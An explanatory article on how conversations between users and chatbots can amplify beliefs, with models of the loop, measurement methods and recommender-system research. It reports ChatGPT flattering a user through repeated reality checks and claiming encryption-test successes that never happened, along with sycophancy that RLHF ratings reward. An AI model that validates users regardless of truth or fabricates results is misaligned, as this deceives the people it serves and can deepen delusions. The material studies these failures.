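# Feedback loops between users and language models that amplify beliefs in conversation

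## How a conversation becomes a feedback loop

A large language model writes text by predicting likely continuations of the text it has just read. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude let users converse with such a model. In a long conversation, the model's replies affect what the user thinks and writes next, and the user's words affect the model's later replies. This feedback loop is often useful because it lets the user and the model narrow down a question together. But it can also amplify a belief, strengthening it more than new evidence justifies. Much of the research on amplification dates from 2025 and 2026, after newspapers reported on people who had formed baseless convictions over weeks of chatting.

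In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter living outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi, then remarked that mathematics looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours of chatting, he became convinced that he had founded a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments, and he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency. Drawing on the full transcript, Hill and Freedman (2025) report in the New York Times article *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral* that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. He stopped believing in the discovery when he described it from scratch to Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

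Gemini was not always more sceptical than ChatGPT. When Hill and Freedman gave Gemini and Claude short excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation and asked for the next reply, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, a profile of Brooks for Toronto Life, reports that Brooks had already asked Gemini leading questions earlier that month, and that it replied that a working version of his theory would make him a modern Einstein. These were not controlled experiments, but they suggest that the text a model was given mattered more than which company's model it was.

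### One turn, step by step

A turn is one user message followed by one model reply. Each turn takes the belief once round the loop:

1. The user holds a belief with some credence, the probability she gives to the claim.
2. She writes a message. The message has an expressed belief, meaning whatever it asserts or endorses, and this may be stronger or weaker than what she privately thinks.
3. The model replies from its context, which is all the text it reads before replying: the new message, the earlier turns, and any stored memory.
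4. She reads the reply and revises her credence.
5. Her next message joins the context along with the reply she has just read, and the next turn starts from there.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) turns these steps into a small mathematical model. In the model, the user voices a claim with a probability equal to her credence, so if she is 70% sure, she asserts it in seven messages out of ten. The bot privately draws a few relevant facts and picks one to mention. An impartial bot picks at random and reports truthfully, while a sycophantic bot picks whatever will most raise her confidence in the opinion she just voiced.

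The bot in this model responds only to the latest message, but a feedback loop still forms because the user retains the history. Real chatbots retain it too, in their context, which grows during a conversation while the model's parameters stay fixed. In Brooks's case, he wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, so over nine-tenths of the accumulated text was the model's own. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, compared chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to the scene. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a psychiatric paper on these loops, also describes how the reinforced belief returns to the chatbot through the context and influences what it writes next.

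### What a reply is worth as evidence

Step 4 is harmless if the user gives each reply the weight it deserves. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for doing so, and it is easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial. A credence of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% is about 2.2, and 99% is about 4.6. On this scale evidence simply adds:

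new log-odds = old log-odds + ln [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

Chandra and colleagues use facts that favour a claim with probability 3/5 if it is true and 2/5 if it is false. Each fact in favour adds ln(1.5), or about 0.41, to a user's log-odds, so the first raises her confidence from 50% to 60%. A second raises it to 69%, and twelve in a row raise it past 99%. An impartial source is unlikely to produce such a run when the claim is false, because on average three facts in five will then point the other way and her log-odds will fall by about 0.08 a turn.

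Now suppose the chatbot agrees whether or not the claim is true. Its agreement is then equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Even fifty such replies provide no evidence for the claim. A user who mistakes them for impartial reports and adds 0.41 to her log odds for each will still be more than 99% confident by the twelfth, even though her arithmetic is correct.

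This tendency to agree with or validate the user regardless of the truth is called sycophancy. Real models are only partly sycophantic, so a "yes" from one is usually some evidence, but weaker evidence than it seems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on one of Brooks's chats, which was more than 200 messages long. According to Milton, they marked 86% of the bot's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery of Brooks's uniqueness. Some of the agreement also looked like test results. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to try the theory on encryption, and when these got nowhere, it reported successes that had not happened. A passed test would deserve far more weight than a compliment, but Brooks had no training in computer science and could not tell a fabricated test from a real one.

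### Three loops on three timescales

The loop within a conversation runs from one message to the next, over minutes or, as with Brooks, weeks. The largest study of it is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's picture of reality. It rated 0.076% of them severe, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. The researchers then sorted 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe into 132 clusters of similar behaviour. In most clusters, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The most common mechanism was validation of what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. Distortion mostly stayed level in conversations where users asked for moral verdicts or for scripts to follow.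 Many of these were long too, so length alone probably does not produce the escalation. Such ratings can show that user and model escalated together, but not which of them drove the escalation.

Stored memory creates a slower loop that runs across conversations. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* explains that ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, which are details the user has asked it to keep, and on past chats. OpenAI says that since April 2025 a background process has also compiled memories from past chats. These memories can enter the context of the next conversation, so a user who opens a new chat to get a second opinion may not get an independent one. Brooks got his second opinion from another company's chatbot, which had none of his ChatGPT history.

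Two 2026 studies measured how stored text changes replies. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) used synthetic conversations in which a user voices a misconception, and compared models that extract and store memories with models that reread the raw chat history. Across three memory systems and five models, memory made sycophancy worse. The extraction step contributed substantially, possibly because a summary keeps the user's claim but drops the hesitation around it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), placing a matching user profile just before a test question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Baseline rates ranged from 14% to 34% depending on the type of question, and the rate rose in all 14 models. The effect was smaller but still present when a long stretch of conversation separated the profile from the question. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with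 sycophancy* (2025) had reported that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, without evidence of a broad increase. The newer results make a broad increase more likely, but they don't measure what the user does after the reply.

The slowest loop runs through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate sample replies, and developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what score a person would give. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Dohnány and colleagues point out that raters like information that supports what they already believe, so the chatbot can learn to validate people because validation feels good at the moment of rating. When users of the released product provide the ratings, the loop closes because the model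 influences the people whose ratings shape its successor.

OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside other changes. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Earlier trials with a small number of users had looked good, as one would expect if users like agreement. OpenAI had finished the rollback before Brooks asked about pi, so the model that encouraged him was the version the company had restored as more balanced.

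Sharma and colleagues found a similar bias in Claude users' ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the model's advice and regretted it. Users can give a thumbs-down for harm they have noticed, but they don't notice that a belief they hold is false. The bias does not necessarily carry straight over into training, however. In the same study, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not much change the rate of troubling replies.

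### What an observer can see

Researchers can collect the text of a conversation, users' ratings, and their answers to survey questions, but they cannot observe beliefs directly. Messages are a poor substitute because people tailor what they say to whoever is listening. When Brooks's brother told him he was having delusions of grandeur, Brooks wrote to ChatGPT that he was now "downplaying it to him", so he was expressing different beliefs to his brother and the chatbot in the same week. Other users may be writing fiction or testing the bot. A survey that asks for a probability between 0 and 100 comes closer to measuring belief, but it still records what a person chose to tell a researcher.

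For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly report the *potential* for distortion. They found explicit signs that a user had taken on a false belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations. They treat this as a likely lower bound, since many people act on a belief without returning to say so. Dohnány and colleagues use "belief", when applied to a chatbot, as shorthand for its capacity to play a character who believes things. The loop requires only this capacity, because the user responds to the content of the reply.

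One way around the problem is to use a simulated user, a program that plays the user's part. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the simulated user is a formula, so experimenters know exactly how strongly it holds a belief at every turn. More often it is a second language model with a persona, such as the characters with varying degrees of paranoia that Dohnány and colleagues had talk to a chatbot. Experimenters can choose the starting belief and run the same conversation hundreds of times without putting anyone at risk. They can learn a good deal this way about how a chatbot responds to such messages, but much less about how a person would respond to the chatbot.

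### "AI psychosis" and ordinary beliefs

Journalists often call cases like Brooks's "AI psychosis". The term has spread into psychiatric writing, but Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, note that it matches no existing diagnostic category. They add that accounts of it feature delusions far more than the hallucinations and disordered thought that often accompany psychosis. They also consider it equally plausible that the illness comes first and leads to heavy chatbot use, which then worsens the illness. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, suspect that the term covers several different things, including psychotic illness in which AI is only the theme, and strongly held ideas that a chatbot has reinforced in someone who is not psychotic.

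Brooks's case shows how hard it is to tell whether a user is psychotic. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chat for the Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but the therapist he saw afterwards did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The same difficulty affects estimates of prevalence. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate comes from automated analysis and includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with a chatbot.

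The five steps don't require a bizarre belief or an ill user. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a woman with doubts about the flu shot. If one headline reports a study finding no link between vaccines and autism, and another on the same day reports a child's severe allergic reaction, a sycophantic bot can increase her doubt by mentioning only the second, without saying anything false. A suspicion about a political party can grow in the same way, through accurate stories that all support it.

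These loops may form most often around personal matters. In the Claude data, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with about 5% for both society and culture and health, and under 1% for software development. Among conversations that could distort beliefs, the most common subject was what another person thinks or feels. For example, someone asks whether a partner's silence means contempt, gets a confident yes, and interprets the next silence as contempt too. The partner is not in the conversation to correct the mistake.

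## When reinforcement of a belief counts as amplification

Amplification is the part of a belief's growth over a conversation that the feedback loop causes and that new evidence does not justify. Some growth is justified. For example, a partner's silence sometimes does mean contempt, and a chatbot that helps someone recognise this has not misled them. Measuring amplification therefore requires comparing the belief's actual growth with how much it would have grown without the feedback loop, and with how much it would have grown if the person had followed only the new evidence.

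One comparison is with the same user when nothing she writes about the claim affects the replies. She still reads what the chatbot writes, but the loop is open. The other is with the credence that the evidence in the conversation warrants. In log-odds:

amplification = actual belief − the larger of (belief with the loop cut, belief the evidence warrants)

The formula applies when the belief has grown and the result is positive. Suppose a user starts at 60% and ends at 90%, which is 2.20 in log-odds. Without the loop, she would have reached 70% (0.85), and the evidence warrants 80% (1.39). The amplification is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81. The loop moved her by 1.35 in total, but part of that movement was justified learning.

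Only new information can justify a change in belief. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) shows that Bayes' rule is the only updating rule under which redundant information leaves a belief unchanged. When a user describes her partner and a chatbot restates her account in better prose, she learns nothing new about the partner.

If a belief keeps growing after the feedback between user and model is removed, something else is causing the growth. A chatbot that argues for the same view whatever users say may persuade many of them, but they don't influence it in return. One-way influence can also affect models. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Grok 4 read long political texts with no user in the conversation, and its stated position then shifted in 27.2% of cases.

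The belief may also have been growing anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) take this rival explanation seriously in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a study of chat logs from people who became delusional while using chatbots. Radio and television have shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them, and chatbots might do the same.

Polarisation is a property of a population. If users who lean towards a claim become more confident in it while those who lean against it become more confident that it is false, the population polarises, and amplification is one possible cause. But if every user starts out 60% confident in a claim and a feedback loop raises them all to 90% without evidence, the loop has amplified the belief without polarising the population.

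### A linear model of the loop

A model with four numbers is enough to show when a loop feeds on itself. Let *u* be how far the user's log-odds stand above what the evidence warrants, and *m* how far the chatbot's endorsement of the claim stands above it. Each depends on both values from the turn before:

u(next) = a·u + b·m

m(next) = c·u + d·m

Here *a* is the user's self-influence, *b* the model's influence on the user, *c* the user's influence on the model, and *d* the model's self-influence. If *a* is 0.8, a user's unwarranted belief loses a fifth of its strength each turn when nothing reinforces it. Mehta and colleagues distinguish the same four influences and estimate from their logs that all are positive.

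After a few turns, *u* and *m* settle into growing or shrinking by a common factor *g*, the loop gain. Then g·u = a·u + b·m and g·m = c·u + d·m. Solving the second equation for *m* and substituting it into the first gives

(g − a)(g − d) = b·c

The larger solution for *g* is the one that matters, and it rises as b·c rises. It equals exactly 1 when b·c = (1 − a)(1 − d). So, provided both self-influences are below 1 and neither cross-influence is negative, the loop is damped when

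b·c < (1 − a)(1 − d)

In words, the two parties must shed unwarranted belief faster than they hand it to each other.

Suppose the self-influences are 0.8 for the user and 0.4 for the model, and the model-to-user influence is 0.3. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the user-to-model influence is 0.5, the product is 0.15, the loop gain is about 1.04, and the unwarranted belief eventually doubles about every 20 turns. If the user-to-model influence is 0.3 instead, the product is 0.09, the gain is about 0.96, and the belief halves every 17 turns. The table shows both cases for a user whose belief starts 1 unit of log-odds too high and a chatbot that starts neutral.

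| Turn | No influence from the chatbot | User-to-model influence 0.3 | User-to-model influence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 4.25 |

Even the growing loop begins with a dip, because the chatbot takes a few turns to pick up the belief.

A damped loop can still amplify a belief, because damping guarantees only that the growth stops, and it may stop far from what the evidence supports. Suppose the user's own suspicion adds 0.1 to her log-odds every turn. On her own, she would settle 0.5 too high, at 62% when the evidence supports 50%. In the damped loop from the table, she settles 2.0 too high, at 88%.

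In a linear model with a gain above 1, the belief grows without limit, which no real belief does. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) uses a nonlinear model instead. Its feedback gain is also a product of two factors, how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how strongly she responds to flattery. When the gain is below a threshold, a user with no initial bias drifts back to being undecided. Above the threshold, being undecided is unstable, and a slight initial tilt determines which of two firm convictions she reaches. At twice the threshold, the paper's equation puts these convictions at about 90% and 10%. Talking her out of one then takes evidence strong enough to overcome the feedback loop, whereas in the linear model every bit of evidence counts the same. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which side of the threshold real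 conversations are on. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar product condition for a population that shares one model.

### Can the next update be predicted?

Measuring *u* directly requires knowing what the evidence warrants, which nobody knows for most questions people bring to a chatbot. The martingale test does not require this knowledge. A well-calibrated reasoner cannot predict the direction of her next update, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident now.

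In the model of Chandra and colleagues, each fact has a three in five chance of favouring the true claim. A user who is 90% confident in a claim has a 58% chance of hearing a supporting fact, which would raise her confidence to 93%, and a 42% chance of hearing an opposing one, which would lower it to 86%. Weighted by those chances, her average confidence after hearing the fact is still 90%. Statisticians call a quantity a martingale when its expected next value equals its current value, as it does here.

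He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a measurement. They collect many pairs of beliefs, one from before some reasoning and one from after it, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A well-calibrated reasoner scores zero on average. A positive score means that higher starting beliefs tend to move up relative to lower ones, so people or models move further in the direction they already leaned.

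He and colleagues applied this regression to six language models reasoning about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 set-ups gave a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the contested opinions. At a score of 0.1, two starting beliefs 50 percentage points apart drift a further 5 points apart with each step of reasoning. In forecasting, where the outcomes became known, higher scores went with less accurate predictions. No user took part, so these scores describe a model's influence on itself. The same regression would work on survey answers that a user gives before and after each reply.

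A sycophantic chatbot makes a user fail the test even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that when someone misjudges where signals come from, her average confidence in a claim after hearing them can differ from her confidence before. Suppose a user is 60% confident in a claim and takes the chatbot for an impartial source of the same kind of facts, so she expects it to support the claim 52% of the time. If it actually does so 90% of the time, her average confidence after one reply is 67%, and anyone who knew about the sycophancy could have predicted the rise.

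A positive score is only a warning sign, because good evidence can also produce one. If users are underconfident, so that claims they consider 70% likely turn out true 90% of the time, good evidence will predictably raise their confidence. The test also misses some failures. For example, if every user becomes 10 points more confident regardless of her initial confidence, the slope is zero.

Measurement error also distorts the score. When a judge reads a belief as too high, the next reading will probably be lower, so random error makes beliefs appear to swing back. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings and got a score of −0.035. When they used the reading from one step earlier to correct for the noise, the score was indistinguishable from zero. If the judge's errors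 were independent from step to step, He and colleagues' positive scores are underestimates. Entrenchment isn't universal, though, since Akke and colleagues found, with the correction in place, that five models choosing laboratory experiments overreacted to new results.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses a companion test for overreaction, based on the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as her uncertainty falls. A user who swings from 50% to 80% and back has changed her beliefs a lot without becoming more certain. If this happens often, she is probably reacting to replies that carry little information.

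### Separating sycophancy from evidence

The martingale test shows that a belief moves predictably, but not why. When a model shifts towards the user's opinion, it may be treating the opinion as evidence, which is sometimes reasonable. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) separates this from sycophancy by asking a model for the same probability under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contains only evidence. The second adds that a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and the third uses "I believe" instead. The shift between the first two conditions measures the weight the model gives to anyone's opinion. Any further shift when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy.

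The questions covered how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a culture would accept it. All six untuned models in the main comparison shifted further when the opinion was the user's than when it was a third party's, but by very different amounts. A third party's opinion added 0.32 to GPT-4o mini's log-odds, and attributing the opinion to the user added only another 0.08. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 barely responded to the third party but moved by 0.62 when the opinion became the user's, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 65%. Comparing only the answers with and without the user's opinion would have given the two models fairly similar scores, 0.40 and 0.55.

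BASIL also checks whether the shift makes the model less rational, judged by the model's own probability estimates. Atwell and colleagues ask the model how likely the claim was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. They combine these answers using Bayes' rule and compare the result with the probability the model actually gives. When GPT-4o mini had already moved too far on the evidence, adding the user's opinion increased its error by about 10 percentage points. When it had moved too little, the opinion reduced the error by about as much. Averaging the two cases makes sycophancy look harmless because the effects nearly cancel.

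The subtraction works only if the user knows no more than the named stranger. That assumption is reasonable for a moral puzzle, but someone asking about her own partner has years of evidence the model lacks, and the model may be right to give her view more weight than a stranger's. BASIL also stops after one answer, so it provides some evidence about the user's influence on the model (*c* in the linear model) but none about what the user does next.

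### Hard cases

Suppose a user suspects that a faulty kettle is tripping her circuit breaker. The chatbot suggests unplugging it, she reports that the trips have stopped, and it suggests plugging it back in to see if they return. They do, and her confidence rises from 60% to 95%. The loop caused this rise, since each suggestion depended on her last report, but it isn't amplification because the evidence warrants it. If the chatbot had simply agreed with her ten times, the same rise would have counted as amplification, even though the belief is true.

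In role-play, the expressed belief can grow stronger without anyone becoming more confident in it. Mehta and colleagues exclude joking, figurative and fictional statements when they label messages as delusional, but these are hard to identify from text, and their human raters agreed only moderately on which user messages were delusional. Chatbots have the same difficulty. One user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) complained that when he or she claimed to be from Mars, the system could not tell playful role-play from genuine detachment from reality.

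Some users escalate no matter what the model replies. The model's influence on them is zero, so the product b·c is zero too, and the escalation comes from the user's self-influence or from events outside the chat. If the model mirrors such a user, the transcript still looks like a feedback loop because both sides escalate together. The only way to distinguish this case from amplification is to change the model's replies and see whether the user's escalation changes. Even without amplification, the model may deserve blame for failing to suggest help.

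The reverse case is a model that pulls everyone to its own view. Here *c* is zero, and users who started on opposite sides converge. The Martingale Score will usually be negative, because users furthest from the model's view move most. Ghosh and colleagues suggest checking for sycophancy by starting several separate conversations from near indecision, with a slight lean one way or the other. The same check works here, since a sycophantic chatbot will offer conflicting evidence to suit each lean, while a chatbot with a fixed view will push every conversation in the same direction.

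### Closed-loop and replay tests

A replay test fixes the user's messages in advance. It is easy to run and repeat, and it can measure how far a model follows a user and how far it follows its own earlier replies. But the model's replies can't affect what the user says next. If we run the growing loop from the table as a replay, with the scripted user held at 1, the model's endorsement levels off at 0.83. The model looks stable, although the belief would keep growing with a live user. A closed-loop test can show this growth because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply.

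Replayed user messages also reflect the model they were originally written in reply to. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *TurnFlow* with a benchmark that tests whether models keep track of a user's changing requirements, a different task from resisting a false belief. They picked scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in live conversation with a simulated user. When they gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, 45.8% of its verdicts flipped to a pass. When they gave the passing model the messages from the failing model's conversation, 54.2% flipped to a fail. Only 3.6% flipped when a model got the messages from its own earlier run. Average pass rates were similar, at 35.0% for replay and 36.5% for live conversation, so the problem can be invisible in a benchmark's overall score.

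A closed-loop test still needs a control and enough turns. If a simulated user's belief grows, the cause could be persuasion or a persona written to escalate, and the experimenter has to rerun the conversation with one path cut to tell which. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a simulated user that adapts to each model's replies, but caps conversations at six turns, which can be too few to detect amplification. In the table, the belief is below its starting level at turn six in both loops, but later quadruples in one of them.

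## What recommender research means by degeneracy, echo chambers and filter bubbles

Researchers modelled feedback loops between people and software before chatbots became popular, mostly in recommender systems. A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products each user sees, usually based on what she and similar users have clicked before. If seeing more of something makes her like it more, her clicks and the system's choices can reinforce each other.

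*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa et al., 2019) describes this loop mathematically. A user's interest in each item is a number, positive if she likes it and negative if she dislikes it. At each step, the system shows her a few items, and she clicks or doesn't click. The system then updates its estimate of her interests, and the interests themselves shift in response to what she saw.

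The paper distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. In an *echo chamber*, repeated exposure to an item or category changes the user by reinforcing her interest in it, positively or negatively. In a *filter bubble*, the system shows her only a limited selection of content. Either can exist without the other. For example, a bookshop that stocks only thrillers puts its customers in a filter bubble even if their tastes never change.

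*Degeneracy* is the drift of a user's interests without limit away from where they began. Jiang and colleagues take the distance between her interests now and at the start, and define two grades:

- Interests are weakly degenerate if the distance sooner or later exceeds any bound, though it may shrink again in between.
- They are strongly degenerate if the distance tends to infinity, so that it eventually stays above any bound.

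Both must happen with probability 1. In the simplest case, the system shows one item at every step and interest changes linearly:

interest(next) = (1 + k) · interest + b

Interest grows exponentially if k is positive and settles at −b/k if k lies between −2 and 0. The factor 1 + k is the loop gain.

Jiang and colleagues also cover random, nonlinear changes in interest. Strong degeneracy follows if the steps are bounded in size and if interest, once it is far enough from zero, moves further out by at least some fixed amount on average. Weak degeneracy has a much looser condition, which is that interest always has some chance of increasing when it is above a certain level and some chance of decreasing when it is below that level. Even an interest that usually falls back towards zero can be weakly degenerate, because over unlimited time a rare series of steps in the same direction will carry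 it past any bound, so weak degeneracy alone is not much reason for concern.

The paper then uses simulations to test how a system's design affects the speed of the drift. A click shifted the user's interest in an item by up to 0.01, and ignoring the item shifted it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The system usually had 100 items and showed five at a time.

**Accuracy.** A system that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed her favourites caused faster drift than two algorithms that had to learn her interests from clicks. Random selection caused the slowest drift. A system that picked the items with the strongest reinforcement caused the fastest drift and also maximised clicks in the long run.

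**Exploration** means showing items other than the system's current best guess. Adding a little random noise to the accurate system's rankings sped up the drift, because it uncovered items with stronger reinforcement than the initial favourites. Adding more noise slowed the drift again.

If a recommender's pool of items is fixed or grows too slowly, the system must show some item infinitely often, but it can limit how often it shows each item if the pool grows at least in proportion to time. Growth at this rate stopped the drift under the learning algorithms, but not under the two fully informed systems, which kept showing the same favourites.

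### What later simulations added

Users' behaviour can narrow even if their interests stay the same. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose true preferences never changed. They compared algorithms trained once with the same algorithms retrained at every step on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. For each user, they found the most similar other user and measured the overlap in the items the two had consumed.

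After a single training, this overlap rose slightly above what ideal recommendations would have produced, then fell back. With repeated retraining it kept rising, but users got no more value from what they consumed. The users who got the least value tended to be the most homogenised. Someone who saw only the click logs might mistake this convergence in choices for a convergence in tastes. Similarly, the beliefs people express can converge without their credences converging.

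Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated and say little about how a real system chooses among them. Their own model uses matrix factorisation, a common technique that describes each user and each item by a list of numbers and scores an item by how well the two lists match. They assume that the user's real chance of liking an item is slightly higher than the system predicts when the item's score is positive, and slightly lower when it is negative. When an item has a positive score, the user therefore likes it more often than predicted, the system raises its estimate, and the user's real chance of liking the item rises slightly above the new estimate.

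Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the estimated preferences grow at every step and never settle. In their simulations, the system steered an interested user towards problematic content by way of milder items, even when problematic content made up only 0.1% of the items. But much of this follows from the model's assumption that the user's tastes are defined relative to the system's latest estimate, so nothing outside the loop limits how far they can drift.

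The same team ran a three-week test on Facebook with 37,000 users in each group, all of whom had been seeing a lot of videos with borderline nudity. For one group, Facebook cut these videos' ranking scores by 90%. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. So a platform can weaken the loop without losing engagement, at least for this kind of content. The test did not measure whether anyone's tastes had drifted.

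### Evidence from real platforms

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme politics. This is hard to test because it requires knowing what a viewer would have watched without the recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) ran four automated accounts for each real user. All four watched the same 60 videos from that user's history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One then watched the next 60 videos the user had chosen, while the other three followed fixed rules, such as always playing the top recommendation.

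The researchers did this for 125 users, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right content. On average, the rule-following bots ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real users had picked, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

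These results apply to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019. They are better evidence about filter bubbles than about echo chambers, because a bot has no tastes that the videos could change, and the real users had already been exposed to the recommender when they made their choices. In this respect the design resembles a replay test.

Other bot studies had found that following YouTube's recommendations led to more extreme videos. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) reproduces both findings in one simulation. When simulated users who started with a far-right video clicked at random, far-right items rose from about 13% to 17% of their recommendations in 20 steps. When users chose according to their own preferences, they never consumed more extreme content than they would have picked from the whole catalogue on their own. Most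 users don't want extreme videos, so they don't click on them, and the system learns to recommend fewer. The simulation uses a single set of parameters and fixed preferences, so it shows only that the two findings are compatible.

Neither study measured opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured them in four experiments with 8,883 participants in total, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In three of the experiments, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that imitated YouTube. After each video, the site recommended four more. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the last video, and in the balanced version two did.

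Slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos in what liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives, but opinions barely moved. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons showed none. The exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. A fourth experiment found no difference between sequences of steadily more extreme videos and sequences of constant extremity. Viewing time in the main experiments averaged 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects over months or in a small, susceptible group.

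Longer field experiments have had mixed results. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment on Meta's platforms in which showing users less from like-minded sources did not make them less polarised. But Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed moved users who had been on a chronological feed towards more conservative opinions. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) gives the researchers' estimate of the shift as 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, users kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to. That could also explain why experiments that switch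 an algorithm off find little effect.

The X result shows that a feed can change its users' opinions, but not that it amplifies opinions they already hold. The algorithm favoured conservative posts, so one-way influence from feed to user could explain the shift. The persistence of the shift did involve users' own actions, because the accounts they chose to follow determined what they saw later.

### Why simulations and experiments disagree

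Researchers use simulations to work out what would follow if exposure changed people in a certain way, and experiments to measure whether it does. Jiang and colleagues prove theorems from the assumption that clicks reinforce interest. The weak effect of exposure in Liu and colleagues' data doesn't contradict those theorems, but it does cast doubt on how well the assumption describes political opinions.

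Degeneracy concerns what happens over unlimited time. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, five exposures change interest in an item by at most 0.05, enough to raise the chance of a click from 50% to 51%. An experimenter who stopped after five items would probably find nothing, although the same system degenerates over thousands of steps. A short experiment therefore cannot tell slow drift from none, but the simulation doesn't show that real opinions drift slowly and without limit.

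Averages can also hide runaway feedback in a few people. If 1% of Liu and colleagues' participants had moved by 0.3 on the opinion scale and everyone else had not moved, the average would have moved by 0.003, far below what the experiments could detect. Users also differ in Kalimeris and colleagues' model, where those most sensitive to exposure drift fastest.

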